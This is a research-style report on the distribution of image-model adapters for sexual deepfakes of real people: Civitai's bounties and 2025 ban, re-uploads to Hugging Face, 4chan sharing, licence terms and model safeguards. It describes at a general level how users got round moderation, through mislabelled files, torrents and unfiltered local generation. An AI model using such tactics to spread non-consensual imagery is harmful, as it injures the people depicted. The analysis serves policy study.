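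Adapters were the most common request, accounting for 2,984 bounties (62%). Another 1,475 bounties asked for finished images. The prizes were small, averaging $6.00 for NSFW requests and $5.30 for the others, and totaled about $27,000. Some requesters mentioned extra payments in the comments, so the true sums were higher.

Forty-eight percent of the bounties were for NSFW content. The researchers counted a bounty as NSFW if any example picture was rated R or above, or if the text included a request for sexual content. This standard is stricter than counting everything above PG, so the 48% is not comparable with Wagner and Cetinic's 80%. The trend was similar, though, and by September 2024 more than half of each week's new bounties were NSFW. NSFW content made up 47% of requests for adapters, 49% of requests for images and 69% of requests for videos.

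The researchers found 323 requests for depictions of real people, nearly 7% of the total. Of these, 289 were for depictions of women and 31 of men. Twenty-four of the 323 counted as NSFW, a figure best treated as a minimum for two reasons. Civitai's rules allowed only work-safe images of real people, so requesters who wanted explicit images had a reason not to say so. For the explicit bounties, the researchers also had to rely on titles and descriptions because the language model they used would not process the pictures. They would therefore have missed any request that identified a woman only by her photographs.

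The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of the bounties for real people, compared with 49% of the NSFW ones. Demand for real people was therefore only slightly more concentrated, and acting against a few requesters would have left much of that demand in place.

Four requesters said that the person in the pictures was themselves or their spouse. One said the photographs showed his or her wife, but only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. Nobody on the site could check this, and the woman had no way to confirm or deny it. Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, nine months before it banned models of real people, though some of these bounties stayed up.

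### Civitai in late 2026

Civitai has changed a great deal since the researchers collected their data. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site attributed its May 2025 ban on content depicting real people partly to new laws in the United States and Europe. The site also lost its card processor that month and stopped selling Buzz by credit card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

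The company then began to separate its sexual content from the rest. In October 2025, Civitai (2025) announced that Civitai Green, its version without sexual content, was now a standalone platform with its own Buzz and credit card payments. Users of the main site would have to pay for NSFW images with a different kind, Yellow Buzz. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* dates the full division to April 2026, when the main .com site became work-safe and mature content moved to a new .red site. It attributes the split largely to pressure from payment companies.

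Civitai's release notes for autumn 2026 confirm that it has two sites, .com and .red. Since November, a model's owner has been able to give the model a different title, description and cover on each site, but its files, versions, reviews and download count are the same on both. Civitai checks the .com listing for mature content while the owner is writing it and again when the owner saves it.

The division between the .com and .red sites affects what visitors see and how they pay, but not where the files are. An adapter could have a harmless page on the .com site and a sexual one on the .red site, with both leading to the same download. Anyone who sees only the .com page, such as a payment company, a regulator or a woman looking for her own likeness, could misjudge the file. Sharing one file does help enforcement, because deleting it should remove it from both sites.

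The .com and .red sites have separate terms of service. In September the company revised the rules on certain kinds of sexual content for the .red site only. In October it added an explicit ban on violence against minors to both sets of terms, and a separate rule against sexual content involving minors in any style to the .com terms. The updates from mid-September to 20 November list no change to the ban on depicting real people.

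Paid requests have become more formal. Bounties continue, and in November Civitai added a directory where users can hire creators directly for work that includes adapters. The site holds the buyer's Buzz until the buyer accepts the work, then pays the creator 48 hours later. Creators can also charge for access to a model and give free access through private links that up to 100 people can claim. Researchers who count only free public downloads will therefore now miss part of what the site distributes.

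In October 2026 Civitai also began refusing to publish files already live under another creator's name and unpublishing copies it finds later. It checks bounty entries the same way. Civitai can evidently recognise and act on a file it has seen before, which a site would also need to do to keep removed adapters from being uploaded again. As the company describes it, however, the check compares new files with models currently on the site, so it protects adapter creators but not the people depicted.

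## What happened when Civitai removed models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 such models. Journalists and researchers followed what happened to the files and some of their users, so the ban provides rare evidence of what a large removal achieves.

Removal means that a site stops offering a file. Displacement means that files and users then move to other channels, but files and users don't always move together. Volunteers might copy thousands of adapters to a site that hardly anyone visits, while someone who has lost a favourite adapter might switch to a nudify app instead of looking for another copy.

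Whether the ban succeeded depends on its aim. If the aim was for Civitai to stop distributing the likenesses of women who had never agreed to it, deleting the files was enough. But a woman depicted by one of these models has more reason to care whether strangers can still get it elsewhere, and most of all whether they are still making sexual images of her. If every deleted file survived in an archive but only a tenth as many people kept using them, the ban would have prevented a great deal of abuse even though the files were still available.

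### Pressure from payment companies

Civitai sold Buzz and memberships by credit card, so it depended on payment processors. In spring 2025, under pressure from them, it banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and several fetishes, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. Civitai still allowed models of real people, but made them harder to find and stopped users from earning money with them.

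These concessions did not satisfy the processor. Around 20 May, Civitai told users that card payments would stop on 23 May. On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people. The company said it needed the change to continue talks with specialist payment partners, and that the change "has to be completed this week".

Civitai also cited the EU's AI Act and the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed that week. The US law makes it a federal crime to publish NCII, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove it on request. But it covers images, not the models that make them, and Medeiros and colleagues note that the removal requirement did not take effect until May 2026. The payment deadline explains the timing better, although the new law may have made payment companies more nervous.

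The ban covered private people as well as celebrities, even if the picture was innocent. Fan art of Indiana Jones was banned if it depicted Harrison Ford. With a rule this broad, moderators don't have to guess what a file is for or whether the person consented. But it also bans political satire and adapters that people have made of themselves. Civitai said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might let it bring some models back.

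The rule is harder to enforce for people who aren't famous, and 404 Media expected automated systems to miss models of them. Earlier requests for deepfakes, and the responses to them, also stayed visible after the ban, according to Biometric Update, a trade news site citing MIT Technology Review.

Payment companies quickly got Civitai to remove models of real people, which criticism had failed to do. Civitai had always prohibited sexual images of real people, but 404 Media had reported since 2023 that users got around this by downloading models and making the images elsewhere. A rival site, Tensor.Art, then "temporarily" restricted its own celebrity and pornographic models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. That closed one of the more obvious alternatives for Civitai's uploaders.

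Payment companies were protecting their own business, and their demands only partly matched the interests of the women depicted. The spring restrictions also applied to fictional scenes with no real victim. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* drew a similar distinction between Civitai's models of real people, which people had used to cause harm, and offensive games that payment processors wanted removed from the online store Steam.

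The payment companies had also been inconsistent. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* had earlier named Civitai as one of the sites for which Stripe, a large processor, handled payments while refusing to work with the adult industry. Stripe later became the card processor for Civitai Green, the work-safe version of the site. Civitai credited this to its moderation system, which let payment partners see how much control it had over what users posted. So the pressure did give Civitai a commercial reason to moderate.

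Pressure from payment processors works only on businesses that need card payments. It doesn't affect volunteers who give adapters away, because they take no payments. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* notes that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after losing its processor.

### The volunteer archive

Before the ban, when Civitai first told users about the pressure from its payment processor, several volunteers started a project to copy everything on the site. By 27 May their group on the chat service Discord had more than 100 members, according to 404 Media.

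Civitai had promised uploaders a short period of continued access to their own models, but other people found that many of the files were already gone. Members of a Telegram channel for sexual deepfakes urged each other to download what they could, then complained that they were too late. One archivist said the group couldn't back up "many thousands" of models.

The earlier warnings probably helped the archivists more than the notice period did. A site planning a similar removal could stop public downloads before announcing the policy, while still letting uploaders download their own files. That would limit last-minute copying, but it would not affect copies people already had, and uploaders could still post their files elsewhere.

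By July the Discord group had hundreds of members, and they were moving the files to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that the uploaders gave the files names such as "LORA" or "Test model". Someone who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them, and their pages did not indicate whom the models depicted. The archivists ran a separate website that listed the deleted models with sample images and linked each one to its copies.

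This arrangement hid the files from moderators, from any woman searching for her own name, and from casual visitors who didn't know about the index.

404 Media found the copies with help from Wagner and Cetinic, who had collected Civitai's records before the ban. They gave the reporter a spreadsheet listing each deleted model's name, old web address and hash, which is a string of characters calculated from a file and identical for every exact copy. The reporter searched the archivists' index for these details, followed the links to Hugging Face and found more than 5,000 models.

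The 5,000 models found are 10% of the 50,000 deleted, but more may have survived. One reporter found them on one hosting site, through one index, less than two months after the ban, while the volunteers were still uploading. The search didn't cover other hosts or private hard drives, and it would have missed altered files, whose hashes no longer matched, and replacements that people had trained since the ban.

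A tenth of the files could also account for much more than a tenth of the use. Volunteers who had to choose may well have saved the best-known models first, and popular adapters get far more downloads than the rest. But a copy named "Test model" probably attracts fewer people than the original did on its own illustrated page. 404 Media's count is strong evidence that thousands of files moved, but it did not report download figures for the copies, so we can't tell how many users followed them.

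### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face's rules banned sexual content "created without explicit consent" but did not explicitly ban models of real people. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might want to mock, but the great majority depicted female celebrities. Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate the models.

The following week, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, described dozens of adapters whose purpose was much clearer. They had explicit filenames and were designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. One was meant to make sexual images of an actress, and she looked like a teenager in the results. A few accounts appeared to have uploaded much of the celebrity material, and one of their profiles mentioned the archive project.

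Transformer sent Hugging Face links to all the models it had reviewed. The company removed only some of them and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. A brief second search found many more models from the same accounts. A Hugging Face spokesperson said the company was always working to identify prohibited content and asked people to report any they knew of. Many of the files are hard to report because their names conceal whom they depict.

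Some of this material was uploaded well before Civitai changed its rules, including the adapter of the teenage-looking actress, which had been on Hugging Face for almost five months by late July. Hawkins and colleagues had also found models of real people on Hugging Face before the ban. Finding such a model there in July therefore does not prove that the ban displaced it, unless it matches one that Civitai deleted.

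A year later, some of the reported files were gone, including that adapter. But most of the uploaders Transformer had identified still seemed to have accounts, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (2026) found another user with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including members of Congress and a senior judge.

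### A 4chan community after the ban

Medeiros and colleagues provide the most detailed record of what users did after the ban. They collected 282,154 comments posted from 9 June to 21 November 2025 in a continuing series of 4chan threads about making sexual images of real people. Two researchers labelled 400 of the comments by hand, and software then labelled the rest.

About 12% of the comments mentioned a resource, such as an adapter, checkpoint, guide or website. Adapters came up most often, in 13,834 comments. File-sharing services appeared in 4,014 comments, more than twice as many as the 1,730 that mentioned a model-hosting site. This is consistent with a move away from hosting sites, but nobody knows how the two compared before the ban.

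Users reposted the same guides in each new thread. The researchers found torrent links in these guides to 156 adapters of 141 female celebrities, and none of men. With a torrent, people download pieces of a file from each other's computers, so no single host can take it down. One commenter said that a favourite maker shared adapters only by torrent because he or she was American, which suggests that fear of American law had changed how people shared the files but had not stopped them from sharing.

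The 156 adapters were very few compared with the 50,000 that Civitai had deleted. Medeiros and colleagues don't report how many of the 156 came from Civitai, and some may have been new. They also counted only the adapters offered in this community's guides, so the number can't be used to estimate how many were in circulation.

Mentions of resources rose briefly in July and August, and the researchers suggest that some sharing may have moved to 4chan after Civitai's ban. That is plausible, but their records begin 18 days after the announcement, so there is no earlier rate to compare with. The records also include only 22 days of comments for June, so June's total could be lower than July's even if people were posting at a steady pace.

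The study also has no control group, such as a forum where people share adapters of fictional characters, which Civitai still allowed. If mentions rose there too, a popular new base model or a general growth in interest would be a better explanation than the ban. In May 2025, MrDeepfakes closed and the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, so even a clear change that summer would have had several possible causes.

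The unanswered requests on the forum are weak evidence that the ban made images scarce. Only 0.4% of requests for generated images got a result, but the same threads had 111,470 comments sharing generated content. People rarely got a made-to-order picture of their chosen target, and strangers may have ignored such requests just as often before the ban. The 0.4% figure may also be too low, because the software labelled 3,625 comments as responses to requests but counted only 983 requests of any kind as fulfilled. Some of those responses may have been helpful advice.

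The new channels were fragile. Many of the guides later disappeared, and a torrent works only while someone who has the file stays online. The community moved to another 4chan board, Adult Requests, on the last day of the study. That board closed abruptly in May 2026.

In *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* (2026), Open Measures, which makes tools for tracking harmful content online, studied what happened next on 4chan's Technology board. It searched for 41 terms related to AI image-making and found more than 36,000 posts between 20 May and 8 September, with an increase in late June and a spike in early August. Many of these posts were harmless, but threads with guides regularly drew replies from people who wanted to make non-consensual intimate images (NCII).

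This analysis has some of the same weaknesses as the 2025 data. It begins after the board closed, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty started in the same month. If the pattern is real, people who could no longer ask strangers for images were learning to make their own in private, where no site could moderate them.

### Whether the ban reduced use or only moved it

Some people conclude from cases like this that removal only moves the files elsewhere. They can point to the copies on Hugging Face, the torrents, and many similar episodes. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, also describes a similar shift after Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking in 2018. Two large sites for sex advertising shut down within weeks, but within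 months advertisements and visitors had increased on sites outside American jurisdiction.

Others conclude that removal raises the effort needed to get an adapter. Civitai's users lost a searchable catalogue with sample pictures and got in its place a set of mislabelled files that they needed a separate index to find. Archivists failed to save thousands of models, and regular makers of sexual deepfakes complained about the loss. Medeiros and colleagues use the ban to support both views, citing it as proof that a hosting site can act effectively and as an example of users switching to other tools.

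Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro come closest to testing these claims properly. They used synthetic control to estimate how the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes affected three other sites. For each section devoted to sexual deepfakes, they found a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site that had closely tracked its weekly activity before 28 April 2025, when the House of Representatives passed the Act. They used that mix to estimate what the deepfake section's activity would have been without the two events, and measured the effect as the difference between this estimate and the actual activity.

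| Section | Weekly measure | Average gap from the estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Site A, deepfakes and fakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Site A, deepfakes and fakes | New contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Site B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
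| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

The researchers calculated the p-values by repeating the analysis as though each of the other sections had been the one affected, and checking how often an equally large departure appeared. Five of the seven results had the lowest p-value the test could produce. On 4chan, the lowest possible value was 0.100 because there were only ten boards to compare.

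Civitai's ban came less than four weeks into the period the researchers measured, and they found no significant decline on these sites. That counts against the view that losing Civitai's catalogue sharply reduced the number of sexual deepfakes, since one might expect such a reduction to cause at least some decline there.

But the study cannot separate the ban's effect from those of other events that spring. Activity on Site A began rising above the estimate in mid-March, around the deadline for sites to assess their risks under Britain's Online Safety Act, so that law may explain part of the rise. An outage had also taken 4chan offline for much of late April. The counts include posts made by any method, so they could rise even if fewer people used adapters.

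The 4chan result is especially hard to interpret. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on the Adult Requests board, 86.1% asked for synthetic sexual images of real people, and most of the targets seemed to be private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates. Civitai had mostly offered adapters of people with some public profile, so much of this demand may have been unrelated to its ban. Even where there was a connection, the rise in requests might mean that more people wanted such images, or that more people could no longer make them without help.

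The files clearly moved, and they probably became harder for newcomers to find. The number of people who gave up is unknown, but it matters most in deciding between the two conclusions.

Researchers could estimate the ban's effect much better with data that already exist or that companies could supply. They could randomly sample Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models, including obscure ones, and search several hosts for copies every month. Weighting each model by its old download count would show how much of the former use the surviving files represent. Hugging Face could compare downloads of the copies with those of the originals. If the copies were soon downloaded nearly as often as the originals had been on Civitai, the ban mostly moved the files. If they were downloaded only a small fraction as often, the ban made them harder to get, provided that downloads through other channels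 hadn't replaced the rest.

The forum evidence would need records from several months before the ban and a comparison group, such as adapters of fictional characters. Even that would miss people who switched to nudify apps or to tools that need only one photograph. Medeiros and colleagues found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, accounted for 12.9% of model mentions in the 4chan threads, slightly more than Stable Diffusion. A fall in adapter downloads would therefore help the women depicted only if the number of new sexual images of them also fell.

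## Controlling the release of base models

Release control means deciding who may obtain a base model's weights, when, and on what terms. The model's developer makes this decision, and it affects every adapter that people later train for the model. Hosting sites act much later, dealing with adapters one file at a time after someone has uploaded them.

### From hosted access to unrestricted weights

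A developer that offers only hosted access keeps the weights on its servers. Black Forest Labs' *EU API Service Terms*, for example, give customers no right to download the FLUX dev model, run it themselves or make derivatives of it.

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps. Under Black Forest Labs' *Early Access Program* (2026), selected customers can try unreleased FLUX models, and the company can revoke their access. A trial like this could expose dangerous abilities while the developer can still withhold the model, but only if somebody looks for them. The program's terms cite computing capacity and performance, not safety, as the reasons for admitting customers gradually.

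A gated download requires people to identify themselves before they get the file. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, the official Hugging Face page for a model with 32 billion parameters, requires visitors to log in, share their contact details, and accept a licence and a use policy. The company gets a list of names, though some may be false. Unsloth's *FLUX.2 dev* explains that Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, has republished the same weights so that people can download them "without a Hub gate". The licence terms are unchanged, but Black Forest Labs doesn't learn who downloads this copy.

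A restricted licence limits what people may do with weights they have downloaded. Unrestricted weights usually come with a licence such as Apache 2.0, which allows modification and commercial use and doesn't ban any particular kind of image. Developers can also combine a gate with a restricted licence, as Black Forest Labs did for FLUX.2 dev.

| Release option | What the developer still controls after the first copy goes out | Who enforces it |
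|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | All use of the model, because only pictures go out | The developer |
| Staged release | All use during hosted stages, but no existing copies once the weights are public | The developer |
| Gated download | Who gets further copies from the official page | The hosting site, on the developer's behalf |
| Restricted licence | Legal claims against misuse, if the developer can find the user | The developer, through complaints to hosts or in court |
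| Unrestricted weights | Almost nothing except the next version | Police and courts, under general law |

### What the licences forbid

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* prohibits generating "unlawful content, including child sexual abuse material, or non-consensual intimate images". It also prohibits uses that violate rights of publicity, which protect a person's name and likeness. Where the law recognises such rights, an adapter made to depict a real person could break the licence even if people only make portraits with it. The restrictions apply to fine-tuned versions as well as the original.

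Users must also either filter out unlawful content or review their pictures before sharing them. A company that runs FLUX for customers can show that it does this, but when someone runs it on a home computer, the only reviewer is the user.

Stability AI (2024) included "low-rank adaptation" models among the derivatives its Community License covers. The detailed restrictions are in a separate document, Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which the company can change. The policy bans CSAM, NCII and all "content relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence". It applies even to people who run the weights on their own machines, so a couple using the model at home to make erotic pictures of themselves would break it.

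Stability AI's ban on sexual content took effect on 31 July 2025, long after people had downloaded the models. Civitai described its response in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). The site stopped running the affected models in its generator and removed the more explicit images made with them, fewer than 6,000 in all. It also stopped running 563 adapters, merges and other derivatives, but left them available for download.

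The new policy therefore led Civitai, a large host, to change its practices within days, but it didn't stop the site from distributing the files. The 563 derivatives it affected were well under 1% of the more than 200,000 adapters that Civitai had hosted that January, and the company said people had made little use of them. The policy didn't apply to Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, the older models that many more people used.

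### Who a licence binds

The FLUX licence is meant to bind people who receive re-uploaded copies. Anyone who downloads or uses the model agrees to the terms, and anyone who passes it on must include the licence and tell recipients that their rights come directly from Black Forest Labs. An uploader therefore can't waive the ban on NCII for other people. At least one user who re-uploaded a smaller FLUX.2 model included the full licence.

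Other developers require anyone who redistributes a model to bind recipients by contract. The licence for LTX-2, a video model, requires distributors to include its restrictions in their own agreements as "an enforceable provision", according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts. The distributor then has a claim against a recipient who breaks the restrictions, but only if it included them in the agreement.

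A court might not enforce either arrangement against someone who received the file with no licence attached, because that person could argue that they never agreed to a contract. They would also have no permission to use the model, but without a contract the developer would need another legal claim, such as copyright, and the law on copyright in model weights is unsettled. The developer has a much stronger case if the recipient saw the terms.

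Even a binding licence does little to help a woman depicted in a fake nude. The FLUX licence gives no rights to third parties, so she can't sue under its ban on non-consensual intimate imagery. She would have to rely on other law or persuade Black Forest Labs to enforce the licence, and the company would still have to find out who made the image. Breaking the licence ends it automatically, but that is unlikely to stop someone who makes criminal images in private.

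Developers have more control over businesses that pay them. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require customers to report figures such as the number of images they generate, or to install tracking software if the company asks. Customers must also delete the models when the licence ends. The company knows who these customers are and can refuse to renew. Gorwa and Veale describe the use of licences to moderate AI models as creative but "potentially unsustainable". Such licences seem most useful against hosting sites and other companies with something to lose.

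### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an example of a popular base model that its developer tried to withdraw. The American company Runway released it in October 2022, according to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn. Runway built on earlier work with a research group in Munich, and Stability AI provided the computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, an index of links to billions of captioned images. The nonprofit LAION compiled the index with funding from Stability AI and Hugging Face.

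In June 2023, Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that offenders were using the model to make CSAM. According to Fortune (2023), researchers believed at the time that image models produced it only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children.

That December, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) examined the dataset. Thiel compared hashes of the dataset's images with those of known abuse images, including hashes made with Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which can also match altered versions. Thiel then searched for similar images and used automated classifiers to find more candidates. The researchers did not look at the abuse images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported matches to an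 American child-protection organisation, and its Canadian counterpart confirmed them where possible.

The search found more than 3,200 suspected images, fewer than one in a million of the roughly five billion in the dataset. Outside organisations confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media. The developers of Stable Diffusion had trained on only parts of the dataset.

Thorn explains that a model can learn to produce CSAM directly from abuse images or by combining adult sexual content with innocent pictures of children. Because the known abuse images were a tiny share of the data, combination was probably the more important route. Removing those images was still necessary, because using them to train a model exploits the children again and diffusion models can memorise individual pictures. But that alone probably wouldn't have stopped the model from producing CSAM.

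LAION took the dataset down immediately. In August 2024 it released a new version after removing more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Thiel praised the improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face the day before LAION's announcement. Two AI safety specialists, David Evan Harris and David Willner, had been asking companies why the model was still available. They reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) that people had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the previous month. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, and Hugging Face said it hadn't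 taken the model down. Neither company publicly said the abuse images were the reason, so other hosts received no clear warning to remove their copies.

Civitai kept the model and hundreds of its derivatives. A spokesperson told Harris and Willner that the company didn't know what the training data contained and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Thorn found no sign that GitHub had removed its copy.

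The model also remained available on Hugging Face because other users had uploaded it. Around January 2025, Hawkins and colleagues found that it was getting more than 3 million downloads a month there. Hugging Face's *Image Generation*, from no later than March 2026, lists one copy with 1.51 million downloads, apparently also for a month, compared with 1.78 million for the newer SDXL. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes another copy, still online in August 2026, as a mirror of Runway's deprecated repository.

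The removal may explain some of the fall from 6 million, because programs that fetched the model from its old address would have stopped working until someone updated them. But better models also became available, and download counts include repeated automatic requests. Anyone who wanted the model could still get it easily.

Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not affect the derivative checkpoints, which work without the original. Thorn found in 2024 that versions of the model further trained on adult pornography were the most popular means of making AI-generated CSAM in dark-web communities devoted to child abuse. Hobbyists and informal groups had made most of these versions. Thorn therefore thinks that even careful data cleaning by the original developers would have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists and groups had cleaned their own data as carefully.

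Runway withdrew the model 22 months after its release and eight months after Thiel's report. An earlier withdrawal might have worked better if every major host had also blocked known copies. Thorn wants hosts to remove models trained on CSAM, including their derivatives, and to accept only replacements rebuilt without that material.

### How much harm another release adds

Kapoor and colleagues focus on the marginal risk, or added harm, of a new base model. Under their framework, an analyst starts with a specific threat, estimates how serious it already is and considers existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the estimate.

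A company that cancelled the release of a new image model in 2026 would give up the model's benefits while preventing little abuse by people who can already make convincing fake nudes with existing models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1 are already on many private computers, along with the adapters people have made for them, and would remain usable after the cancellation.

One reply is that more realistic images do more harm. They make it harder for investigators to identify children who are being abused now. Thorn examined samples from communities devoted to child sexual abuse and found that the photorealistic share of AI-generated CSAM rose from 66% in June 2023 to 82.8% in a later update. But photorealistic AI images remained at about 1% of all the CSAM files shared in the communities Thorn sampled. Derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular tools there, so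 some of the gain in realism may have come from better fine-tuning of an old model, which withholding newer models wouldn't have prevented.

A new model can also make abuse possible for people who found the old tools too difficult, and the marginal risk is probably greatest when it does. Uploads of real-person adapters grew faster after FLUX.1 came out, which fits this concern, although some makers may have been remaking their old SDXL adapters. Models that edit pictures from reference images could make a bigger difference, because the user may not need to train anything. Nudify apps already spare users that work, but only while their operators keep them running.

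The result also depends on which older tools the analyst uses for comparison. If each of five successive models increased the total harm by 10% over the one before, each increase might look acceptable, but together they would raise the total by 61%. An analyst who compared the fifth model with the tools available before the first would see the full increase, but would wrongly attribute all of it to the fifth developer.

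Developers also need to compare a new model's benefits with those of older open models. If the older models already allow most of the abuse that the new one would, they may also provide much of what researchers and artists would gain from it. A developer that counts only the added harm but all the benefits will make the release look better than it is.

### The case for open weights

Open models let outsiders check developers' work. Researchers can test a model without asking its developer, repeat the test on the same version years later, and study how fine-tuning changes it. Thiel's investigation also needed open data, because the weights alone wouldn't have revealed where the training pictures came from. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry lists gated weights for FLUX.2 dev but no sources for its training data, so outsiders can't check that model the same way.

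For artists, the main benefit of open models is control. An illustrator can teach an open model a personal style and keep using that version after the developer moves on, whereas a hosted service can change or close. Hugging Face (2026) reported that users were increasingly making their own adapters and other derivatives, and that the site grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models of all kinds in 2025. About half the models had fewer than 200 downloads, but an adapter made for one comic may be useful even if only one person uses it.

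People who run a model locally don't have to send their prompts and pictures to a company. This matters to a designer working on an unannounced product, or to anyone editing family photographs. The same privacy protects someone making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and a developer can't offer it only to honest users.

Open weights also help smaller companies compete. If the licence allows commercial use, a studio can adapt a model and offer its own service without paying the developer for every picture. A non-commercial licence removes much of this benefit because a business must then buy permission.

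Hosted access can provide some of these benefits, such as basic customisation and supervised research, but it can't give users privacy from the provider. A gated download with a restricted licence preserves most of the benefits to researchers and artists, but it also leaves most of the danger in place, because anyone who gets the weights can still fine-tune them in private.

### What developers did before recent releases

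Black Forest Labs released its FLUX.2 models under different terms. It released FLUX.2 dev in November 2025 under a non-commercial licence and gated the official download. In January 2026, it added the smaller klein models, which it described as its fastest yet and able to make a picture in under a second on consumer graphics cards. The version with 4 billion parameters had an Apache 2.0 licence, while the one with 9 billion was for non-commercial use only.

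The smallest model, which is the easiest to run at home, therefore has the fewest legal restrictions. If the licences were mainly meant to prevent misuse, one might expect the company to worry most about the model that the most people could use, although the larger ones may produce more convincing fakes. The choice makes more commercial sense, since the company can give away a small model to attract users and sell rights to the larger ones.

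In April 2024, Stability AI joined nine other companies in publicly committing to child safety principles from Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, which include removing CSAM from data before training a model on it. A spokesperson told Harris and Willner that Stability AI had added "robust safeguards" to the models it released after Stable Diffusion 1.5, including filtered training data. The company reports on its progress once a year, while Civitai reports every three months, according to Thorn.

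Thorn's late-2024 list of signatories did not include Alibaba, which makes the Qwen-Image models, or Black Forest Labs, which had launched only that August. Companies that signed faced no legal penalty for breaking their promises. Thorn thought the risk to their reputation might still persuade large companies to comply, but expected it to matter less to the hobbyists who made most of the derivatives.

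## Safeguards built into the model

A developer that releases a model's weights can still try to limit what the model will draw. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company filtered the training data for its FLUX.2 models, trained the models to suppress certain concepts, and supplied separate filters for people who run the models. The first two measures shape the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets their effects, while the separate filters work only where somebody chooses to run them.

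### Filters around the model

A filter is a program that checks a prompt before the model receives it, or a picture before the user sees it. On a hosted service, the provider runs the filter on its own servers, so customers can't skip it.

Civitai checks both prompts and pictures in its generator. By April 2025, it had flagged 338,292 prompts for child sexual exploitation and found 191 pieces of AI-generated child sexual abuse material among the results, according to *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a Thorn progress report based on companies' own accounts. A few months earlier, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) put flagged prompts at 0.027% of all requests. The software that scans Civitai's pictures was only 75% to 80% accurate, so the true number of abusive images could be higher than 191.

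On a private computer, the user decides which programs run. An advertising designer may want a filter that catches accidental nudity, but someone making NCII has no reason to keep one. NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, a web page for the smallest FLUX.2 model, advises users to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls. This is sensible for a company with customers but means little for a person working alone, who has no other users to monitor.

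The company Invoke offers image generation both as a hosted service and as free software. It detected 3,302 prompts for child sexual exploitation on the hosted service and reported them all. It has no figures for the free software because it can't see what people do with their own copies. Invoke told Thorn that it hadn't expected so many attempts on a commercial service, where users know they may be monitored.

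Filters seem to add a lot of protection when providers run them. Tests that Black Forest Labs commissioned from Cinder, a testing company, suggested that standard moderation could nearly eliminate the abusive outputs the lab's models still allowed. The drawback is false alarms. Invoke deliberately sets its filter to flag too much, and Civitai's moderators have had trouble applying a consistent standard to cartoon characters who look young.

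### Filtering the training data

Developers can also leave material out of the training data, starting with known abuse images. A model can still produce such images by combining what it learns from innocent pictures of children and from adult pornography, so under Thorn's principles, companies should also address the risk of having both in the same training data.

To stop a model from combining sexual content with depictions of children, a developer has to leave one of them out of the training data. Black Forest Labs removes several categories of nude and pornographic images, along with known CSAM. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, separates sexual content from depictions of children. It says its detector for sexual content is about 95% accurate but its age-estimation tools are less so. A developer could also remove all images of people. The makers of GLIDE, an early image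 model, trained a version this way, and it couldn't generate people. A modern image model with that limitation would be useless for most customers.

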